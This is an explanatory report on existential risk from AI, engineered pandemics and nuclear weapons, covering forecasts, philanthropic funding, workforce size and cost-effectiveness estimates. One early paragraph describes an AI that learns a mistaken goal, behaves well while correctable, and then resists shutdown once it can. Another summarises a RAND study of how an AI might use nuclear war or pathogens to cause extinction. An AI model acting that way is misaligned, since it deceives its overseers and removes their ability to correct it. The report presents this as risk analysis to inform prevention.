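# Philanthropic funding and career choice as levers for reducing technological existential risk

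## What is technological existential risk, and who can reduce it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Technological existential risk is existential risk from things people make. Most of the literature concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Private donors can reduce the risk by making grants, individuals through their choice of job, and governments by spending public money and passing laws.

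The emphasis on technology is based on track records. Humans have survived some 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and plagues, so the chance that nature ends the species in any given century is probably small. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey of the field by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a rough estimate from the five mass extinctions in about 540 million years. That is roughly one per 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century, though Open Philanthropy's staff could readily believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. There is no comparably long record for nuclear weapons, which date from 1945, and none at all for AI systems more capable than people.

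### Catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity might recover. Definitions differ, so probabilities of "catastrophe" given by different authors often refer to different events. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, count events that kill at least 5 billion people. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 set the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risk" more loosely, for anything that could worsen humanity's long-run course, including a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards.

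The argument for singling out extinction goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because a billion years of history could still follow the first war. He thought most people would disagree. Many people reject his argument and hold that nobody loses anything by never being born. Shulman and Thornley argue that the practical case for prevention does not depend on Parfit's view, because the potential deaths of billions of people now alive are enough to justify far more prevention than governments attempt.

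A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could burn cities and produce enough smoke to dim the sun for years, causing most crops to fail. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected famine deaths. Shulman's own figure is lower, though still in the billions, and some modellers doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects. Even the worst case might not be an existential catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the most widely quoted estimates in the field, says in his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* that scientists know of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of that time would lead to human extinction, but he expects the arsenals to grow.

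An engineered pandemic could involve a virus that spreads like COVID-19 and is almost always fatal, like untreated rabies. Someone could build such a virus, and it could escape or be released deliberately. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why a designed disease could not combine the two properties. Parts of this scenario have already happened. Laboratories have leaked pathogens, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the skill. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, written for entrepreneurs who give to charity, notes that scientists have made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch.

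Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the system can learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training. In one small experiment, researchers trained a model on a video game in which it had to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still ran to the right. The fear is that a far more capable system with an equally mistaken goal would behave well while its developers could correct it, then stop doing so once it could defeat any attempt to shut it down.

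In Scientific American, a scientist describes how a sceptical three-person team from RAND, the American policy research institute, examined whether such a system could kill everyone. They worked through how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to do so, leaving aside whether it would have that goal. They concluded that it would be very hard, but they could not rule it out.

### How likely is it?

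Ord's figures are personal judgments. He based the one for AI on a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it comes. The survey figure in the table comes from Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace's 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The other two rows come from the 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants included specialists in the risks and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals, and several of the figures for single risks come from readers' comments beneath it.

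| Who estimated | What they estimated | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | about 17% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | – | – | – |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.55% | 6% |
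| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about 25 times the superforecasters' estimate. Some of the gap arises because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the tournament's organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. But definitions cannot explain why the specialists and the superforecasters, who answered the same question, differed by a factor of seven or eight. Ord and the superforecasters also rank the risks differently. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord puts the existential risk from pandemics at thirty times the risk from nuclear war. Donors would therefore spend their money rather differently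 depending on which ranking they trusted.

No event has ever met Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe, so forecasters cannot estimate the risk from past frequency. They rely instead on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, extrapolation from smaller disasters, and trends in technology. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups in the tournament gave similar answers wherever good past data existed, as with natural epidemics and global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

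Waiting until 2100 will not help much in judging which forecasts of AI extinction were better. A forecaster who gave extinction by then a 0.4% chance gave survival 99.6%, and one who said 3% gave it 97%. If the world reaches 2100 intact, that will favour the first forecast over the second by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

Short-range accuracy has so far not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers, and participants' accuracy on those bears almost no relation to their views on long-run risk. Specialists and superforecasters both badly underestimated the pace of AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters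 2.3%. This is evidence against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI advances, but weaker evidence on whether fast progress would lead to extinction, which seems to be the main disagreement. When asked to assume that AI with general human-level ability arrives by 2070, the median superforecaster raised the chance of extinction only from 0.38% to 1%.

The specialists' estimates also have weaknesses. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and has long treated these risks as a priority. The two groups were paid to debate for four months, but neither changed its view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence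 to confirm what they already thought. The wording of questions also affects estimates, at least among laypeople. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a caveat from Ord's book that readers should take only "the right order of magnitude" from his figures. Even that is optimistic for AI, since serious estimates of its risk span more than one order of magnitude. Still, the lowest median in the table, a 0.4% chance of losing 8 billion people, is an expected loss of 32 million.

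Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate an individual's risk of death. They take his 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics, and add his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which is much more likely than an existential catastrophe caused by one. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) gives about 0.83, which leaves a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. If at least 5 billion of 9 billion people die in such a catastrophe, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. This estimate is only as reliable as Ord's inputs, and Shulman and Thornley themselves question the assumption that the risk is spread evenly.

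### Why the work is undersupplied

Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. Economists' standard explanation for this kind of neglect is that safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid, and one person's safety leaves no less for others. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people gains $4 billion from it, so if the country counts only its own gain, it won't fund the measure. Neither will any other country of that size or smaller, even though the world would gain ten times the cost.

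That cannot be the full explanation, because Shulman and Thornley calculate that the benefits of many measures to living Americans alone would exceed their cost, and the United States still does not take them. Founders Pledge adds some political and psychological reasons. Future people, who have the most to gain, cannot vote or pay anyone for protection. The dangers are unprecedented and fairly unlikely, so leaders seldom think about them. People also respond to a threat to 100 million lives much as they do to a threat to one million.

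When stricter laboratory rules prevent a pandemic, nobody knows they were saved, and the official who tightened the rules can also point only to their cost. Ord reports that even COVID-19 did not bring a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, and that such spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Many biosecurity specialists had expected a burst followed by neglect.

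The problem is worse for companies that build AI, because a company that is cautious falls behind its rivals. Shulman and Thornley point out that a version of the winner's curse also applies. If several developers each decide for themselves whether a powerful system is safe to release, the first to release it will most likely be the one that most underestimates the danger. The risk to the world therefore depends on the most optimistic developer, even if the average developer judges well.

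None of this proves that extra money or effort would work. Founders Pledge infers that donors can find unusually good opportunities because the field is neglected, much as investors can in uncrowded markets. That is plausible, but a field may also be neglected because nobody knows what to do in it. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2014 that it had no strong understanding of how additional funding would reduce risk.

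### Donors, workers and governments

An unconstrained philanthropist answers to no voters, shareholders or fixed mandate and may fund any lawful cause, and so has more freedom than any other donor. They can back an unknown researcher within weeks, and they can't be voted out or fired if nine projects out of ten fail. This freedom suits work that few voters would pay for. Shulman and Thornley's chief example is a refuge designed to help civilisation recover after a disaster, which would do little for people alive today but might matter enormously later. However, even a very large private fortune is small beside the annual budget of a rich state, and a philanthropist has no power to license a laboratory or take a missile off alert.

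A donor can spread money over a hundred grants, but a worker has only one career. Someone who trains for ten years in virology and then finds that the real obstacle was regulation cannot get those years back. Donations, however, only help if someone does the work. The five funding opportunities that Founders Pledge recommended in 2019 were all research or policy groups, so a gift to any of them mainly pays for skilled people's time. Where those people are scarce, an additional skilled worker may be more valuable than an additional donation.

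Governments can fund work on a large scale, and only they have the legal authority to do things like compel laboratories to work more safely. The measures that Shulman and Thornley draw from the 2023 US federal budget include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. But governments answer to voters, who have limited concern for people not yet born, and annual budgets and electoral terms are poorly suited to a danger spread over a century. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy could never impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, and they do not think it should.

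Nuclear arms control shows how much donors, specialists and governments depend on one another. Ord credits specialists outside government, funded by private donors, with helping to convince the United States to create New START, the treaty with Russia that limited both countries' nuclear forces. Only the two governments could sign it. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the field's funding before withdrawing. Specialists then had to leave for other careers, at a time when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to war than anyone had expected when Ord was writing his book.

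## How much money and how many people go into it now?

Private funders gave about half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and may commit around $1.8 billion in 2026. Recorded private funding for biosecurity is about a tenth of that, and nuclear work gets even less. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, could one day bring charities hundreds of billions of dollars more. Very little of that wealth has a recipient yet, and most of it may go to causes other than catastrophic risk.

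### The main funders of AI safety

More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

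The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Manifund runs an open platform where selected individuals make grants on their own judgment. The figures below come from the funders' announcements, grant lists and job advertisements, or are estimates where those sources give no figure.

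| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million | First-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | up to $250 million | A guess; $130 million announced |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan, which may include other causes |
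| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million | Its stated range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | about $20 million | An estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet founded | about $20 million | An estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | about $6 million | First-half total, doubled |

The 2025 column adds up to about $490 million and the 2026 column to nearly $1.8 billion. Both totals count some dollars twice because funders give to one another. Lightcone Commons, for example, gets its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. The 2026 total also depends on some weak guesses. If Longview gave nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation stopped at $130 million, the total would be about $1.5 billion.

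Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the 2025 total and should supply a little under 60% in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one funder. Losing its support would still hurt the field more than the MacArthur Foundation's exit hurt nuclear work or the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hurt effective altruist charities.

### What the totals count

Figures for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety differ because they count different grants. The public grants from its AI fund and its general global catastrophic risks fund total about $400 million. That total probably includes some policy and cross-cutting grants that the $351 million figure excludes, and it omits any grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish.

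Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a much lower figure, $157 million, for technical AI safety alone, up from $46 million in 2024. The letter puts the funder's 2025 giving to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, at over $1 billion, so AI safety in the broader sense received about a third.

Money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore also pay for work in 2027 and 2028, and charities' spending will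 grow more slowly than the amounts committed.

Forecasts of giving can also be too high or too low. According to the March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff might prioritise building new organisations that could absorb more money later. A few months later, its commitments were on course to nearly triple.

### Biosecurity and nuclear weapons

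Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million partway through 2026. Other private funders also support biosecurity, so the field's total is higher. The OpenAI Foundation also lists detecting and preventing biological threats among its aims.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed more than five dollars to AI safety for every dollar to biosecurity. That ratio falls between Ord's estimate that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and the superforecasters' estimate that it is forty times as dangerous. Funding need not match relative danger exactly, because the right split also depends on what useful projects exist and what they cost.

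Nuclear philanthropy is much smaller. Around the time the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, estimates of all private funding for the field were in the tens of millions of dollars a year. To replace MacArthur's 45% share, the remaining donors would have had to give about 80% more. Even then, nuclear work would have received far less in a year than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026.

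### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. It priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that the company and its staff had set aside shares worth about $156 billion for charity, at roughly $95 a share. Canelakes calculates that they were worth about $144 billion at $87.64 a share. A few days of ordinary trading reduced their value by $12 billion, more than twenty times what the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025.

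About half of that sum belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion at the lower price. The company wholly owns the fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the share price rises by a further 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. The first addition would come at about $124.50 a share and be worth more than $40 billion.

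Anthropic has set no timetable for distributing the money. According to The New Indian Express, the company mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of a problem that might need bolder action. The fund could pay for work on catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not so far announced that it will reserve any of the money for it.

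The other half comes from employees. About half the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the staff's own pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, both at $95 a share.

Holders cannot yet sell or give away most of these shares. A lock-up agreement, which stops insiders from selling straight after a listing, makes most holders wait up to 180 days, though some can sell part of their holding earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must schedule sales under a fixed plan, and many will have to wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. The Associated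 Press, in a report carried by the broadcaster KSL, says many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity quickly. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the final recipients later. American law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts. They hold over $300 billion, and about a quarter of that goes out each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, and with no investment returns, about a third of a gift made today would still be in the account after four years.

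### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their shares. Those pledged shares would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, and TechCrunch's estimate does not include them. But the company's US securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also face the longest lock-up, of up to a year, although they can sell some shares after about six months.

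In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which made the promised 80% of the seven fortunes worth about $21 billion. Ten months later, the same percentage was worth more than five times as much, and its value could fall just as fast.

Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will serve the public good. On the figures above, the Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges with their match, and the founders' pledges add up to about 18% of the company, which is reasonably close. However, nearly half of that comes from the founders' pledges, which the founders are free to withdraw.

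The sums Anthropic has already assigned to specific purposes are much smaller. They include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these is mainly about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's closest funding to that is $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending and not part of the charitable total.

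### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It owns 26% of the company, a stake that *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued at about $220 billion in May 2026. Until recently the foundation gave away almost nothing, granting $7.6 million in 2024 according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). In October 2025 it promised $25 billion without saying by when, and in March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion, less than 0.5% of the value of its stake, over the following year.

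Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced in 2026 are unrelated to catastrophic risk. It has given $100 million to life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

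Its work on catastrophic risk belongs to a programme called AI resilience, which Zaremba introduced in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The business site Blockchain News reported that the programme launched with $130 million. That is about a third of the $405 million in these four sets of grants, but the programme also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on children, so the share for catastrophic risk is smaller. For the same reason, the $250 million expected for 2026 in the table of funders probably overstates AI safety funding.

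The next table separates money with a stated purpose from promises and from shares that have value only on paper. The Anthropic figures use the price of $87.64.

| Source | Assigned to a purpose | Promised | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the company | $400 million, for jobs research, fellowships and local charities | Match for staff pledges, $49 billion | Public Benefit Fund, $74 billion |
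| Anthropic's employees | No total known | $21 billion | Their other shares |
| Anthropic's co-founders | No total known | $118 billion, revocable | The 20% they have not pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $405 million, of which $130 million for AI resilience | $1 billion within a year; $25 billion with no date | $220 billion stake |

Nobody yet knows how much of this wealth will go to reducing catastrophic risk, but even a small share would change the field. One percent of the $144 billion from Anthropic and its staff is about $1.4 billion, close to three times what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025. However, many staff care about other causes, and charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare all hope to receive some of the money.

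### How much might arrive each year

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted estimate of new philanthropic spending. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives her range as $37 to $100 billion a year across all causes. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be an increase of 6% to 16%. Giving 5% of even the lower figure to AI safety would roughly double the AI safety funding expected for 2026.

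The estimate depends on how quickly rich people give. Ransohoff assumes they give about 10% of their wealth a year, but Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that in the two earlier waves of American fortunes, giving stayed at about 1% or 1.5% a year, even among the rich. At that rate, her $37 billion would shrink to between $4 and $6 billion. The discussion also allows that her estimate may be far too low, presumably because the fortunes could keep growing.

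Donors may give faster this time. Anthropic's match rewards staff who pledge, and people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have less reason to put off giving until old age. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom KSL quotes, thinks AI's danger and promise should make these donors feel more urgency than their predecessors did. But he notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, adds that spending philanthropic money is hard and that having it does not automatically lead to spending it.

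The historical rate seems the safer starting point for the founders because their pledges are not binding. It is probably too low for the staff's matched shares, since that money is already being moved into charitable accounts. Coefficient Giving expects philanthropic capital to grow but says the amount and timing are unclear. It is expanding now partly so that organisations will be ready, a decision that depends on whether it is better to give early or to wait.

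### How many people work on it

The best-known recent count for AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked full time on AI safety, and reached a total of about 1,100, up from his estimate of about 400 for 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 did other work such as policy and advocacy. The total depends on which organisations he listed, and it probably misses university researchers who do relevant work under another name. The real number could easily be several hundred higher, but that would still be far fewer than the 5,300 people who work at Anthropic alone.

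People working on biosecurity and nuclear risk are harder to count. Thousands of people run public health laboratories, inspect nuclear material or serve in the armed forces, but only part of their work affects the risk of catastrophe. Someone who tracks seasonal flu, for example, may also be the first to notice an engineered virus. A count could range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on how many of these people it included.

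Funding gives a rough idea of how many specialists private donors can support. If one full-time post costs $200,000 a year including overheads, Coefficient Giving's $150 million for biosecurity would pay for at most 750 person-years of work, and fewer if some of the money bought equipment. At the same cost, $40 million a year for nuclear risk would support at most 200 people. Neither figure includes government staff.

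Funding for AI safety is now growing much faster than the workforce. Giving in 2025 came to about $450,000 per person in McAleese's count, and the amount expected for 2026 is about $1.6 million per person, using the same count. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the workforce has grown since the count, many grants cover several years, and some money pays for computing power. AI companies also pay their own safety staff. Still, Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own main constraint is staff time.

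Training programmes are the most direct way to increase the supply of workers. One of the largest, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to several cohorts a year of around 100 each, according to Coefficient Giving. MATS accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. At that rate, two cohorts a year would add about 160 people annually, or 15% of the 2025 workforce, though some of them would have entered the field anyway. Available funding is set to more than triple over the same period.

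## How can one estimate what an extra dollar achieves?

Most estimates multiply three quantities: how much is at stake, how much of the problem extra work would solve, and how much one dollar adds to the work already under way. Donors can roughly estimate the stakes and current spending. But nobody has measured how much extra work reduces the risk of extinction, and different guesses can change the estimated cost of saving a life by a factor of a thousand.

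### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised this approach, usually known as the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turned it into a product of three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
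- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives, that a 10% increase in spending solves 1% of it, and that the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it saves 1,000 lives at $1,000 each. If the field spent $100 million a year, the same gift would be a 1% increase and save only 100 lives.

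The result is only meaningful if all three ratios describe the same problem. Someone who counts only charitable spending on AI safety will find the field more neglected than someone who also counts what AI companies spend on it. The narrower count is fine if tractability is also judged by what a larger charitable budget would add to the companies' work. But combining the charitable budget with the effect of increasing all spending, including the companies', would overstate what an extra dollar achieves.

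80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in ranking one problem above another only when their scores differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it does not believe the true differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

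### Logarithmic returns

The second and third ratios depend on how quickly a field runs out of good projects. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in a field with many different problems, returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If the benefit is k × ln(R), where R is the field's spending and k is a constant, then one more dollar adds k ÷ R. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good when the field spends $1 billion as when it spends $100 million.

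The argument for logarithmic returns is that people do the cheap, valuable projects first, and that the costs of worthwhile projects vary enormously. Some evidence supports this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. American approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt grants that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason.

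He expects the rule to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be better, and near its end, when they may be worse. One study he cites found that the number of leading contributors rose with the logarithm of total contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Annual giving to AI safety is on course to rise from about $490 million to $1.8 billion. After that increase, an extra dollar would do 73% less good if returns are logarithmic, but only 48% less if they follow the square root.

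*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, objects that some work achieves little until all its parts are in place. For example, doubling a $1 million budget would hardly help get a new vaccine to billions of people, whereas doubling a budget of several billion dollars might. If making AI safe is similar, a small budget doesn't indicate that the next dollar is valuable. *Against neglectedness* also argues that even a brief look at what a field could do with more money is better evidence than a general presumption in favour of neglected fields. That seems right, and logarithmic returns are best treated as a starting assumption for donors who know little about a field's projects.

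### A worked example

This example uses the $1.8 billion expected to be spent on AI safety in 2026, but the effects are invented. Suppose that doubling the field's spending for a year would cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points.

Under logarithmic returns, k is 0.5 ÷ ln(2), or about 0.72 percentage points. Dividing k by 1,800 gives the effect of an extra $1 million, which is about 0.0004 percentage points, or 0.04 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). One basis point therefore costs about $25 million. In a population of 8 billion, a one-basis-point reduction in risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at about $31 per life.

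The next table repeats the calculation with weaker effects.

| Doubling spending cuts the risk by | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $25 million | $31 |
| 0.05 percentage points | $250 million | $310 |
| 0.005 percentage points | $2.5 billion | $3,100 |
| 0.0005 percentage points | $25 billion | $31,000 |

*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the cost of saving a life through the most effective traditional charities at about $3,500. At that price, counting only people alive today, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $2.8 billion. Doubling the AI safety budget would therefore save lives at a lower cost than those charities if it cut extinction risk by more than about half a basis point. That is a small reduction compared with the risks in the forecasts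 above, but no experiment could show whether the field would achieve it.

Counting lives also ignores how long people would otherwise have lived. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the years that people now alive stand to lose, and estimates that they would lose 247 billion if everyone died tomorrow, an average of 32.5 each. At $25 million per basis point, that is about $1 per year of life. The cost per year is higher if the danger is decades away, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

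### How wrong could the guess about tractability be?

Cotton-Barratt offers some reassurance. He considers a problem that one breakthrough would solve, where nobody knows how hard the breakthrough is. The value of an extra dollar is then roughly

(annual benefit of a solution ÷ annual spending) × (chance of eventual success ÷ ln(how many times past spending it might take))

In his example, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. An extra dollar would then produce about $22 of benefit. If reaching the same chance took 10,000 times past spending, the benefit would fall only to about $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty.

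So a donor can badly misjudge how much work a problem needs without badly misjudging the value of helping. But the formula also includes the chance of eventual success, and the logarithm doesn't reduce the effect of errors in that estimate. Cotton-Barratt notes that tractability is much lower if the problem may be impossible or if a solution is out of reach for now. This matters for AI safety because people disagree about whether today's research can do much to make far more capable systems safe.

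Timing also matters differently for AI control than for fusion. In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra money mostly makes a solution arrive earlier, and society benefits from having it for those additional years. But a method for controlling advanced AI has to arrive before the systems it is meant to control. Bringing it forward by a year could secure its full value if it would otherwise have come a few months too late, and would add very little if it would have arrived in time anyway.

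### Published estimates

The best-known early estimate is in Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which uses asteroids as its example. Matheny assumed that, without an extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived. Extinction would then eliminate 16 million billion years of life, and a system to find and deflect asteroids would save a year of life for about $2.50.

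Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the same method to engineered disease. They estimated that bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century would cost $250 billion. The World Bank had estimated that these improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the improvements would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1% of its size, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

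They estimated the risk in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The second put the chance that research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic somewhere in the world at 0.016% to 0.8% a year, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law. For biological and chemical weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. The highest of the resulting estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest.

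The first column of figures below gives the published results, which count future people. The other two columns give the same results in the units of the worked example.

| Estimate | Cost per year of life, counting future people | Cost per basis point | Cost per life among 8 billion people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, asteroids | $2.50 | $4 trillion | $5 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | $0.13–$5 | $125 billion–$5 trillion | $160,000–$6 million |
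| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $18–$50 trillion | $22–$63 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $31–$1,600 trillion | $39 million–$2 billion |

These projects look cheap almost entirely because the estimates count people not yet born. If we count only people alive today who would be saved from extinction, the projects cost far more per life saved than the best traditional charities. This conversion undervalues health systems, which would also prevent many ordinary deaths, but it shows how much the published estimates differ from the hypothetical AI example, in which reducing risk by one basis point costs $25 million.

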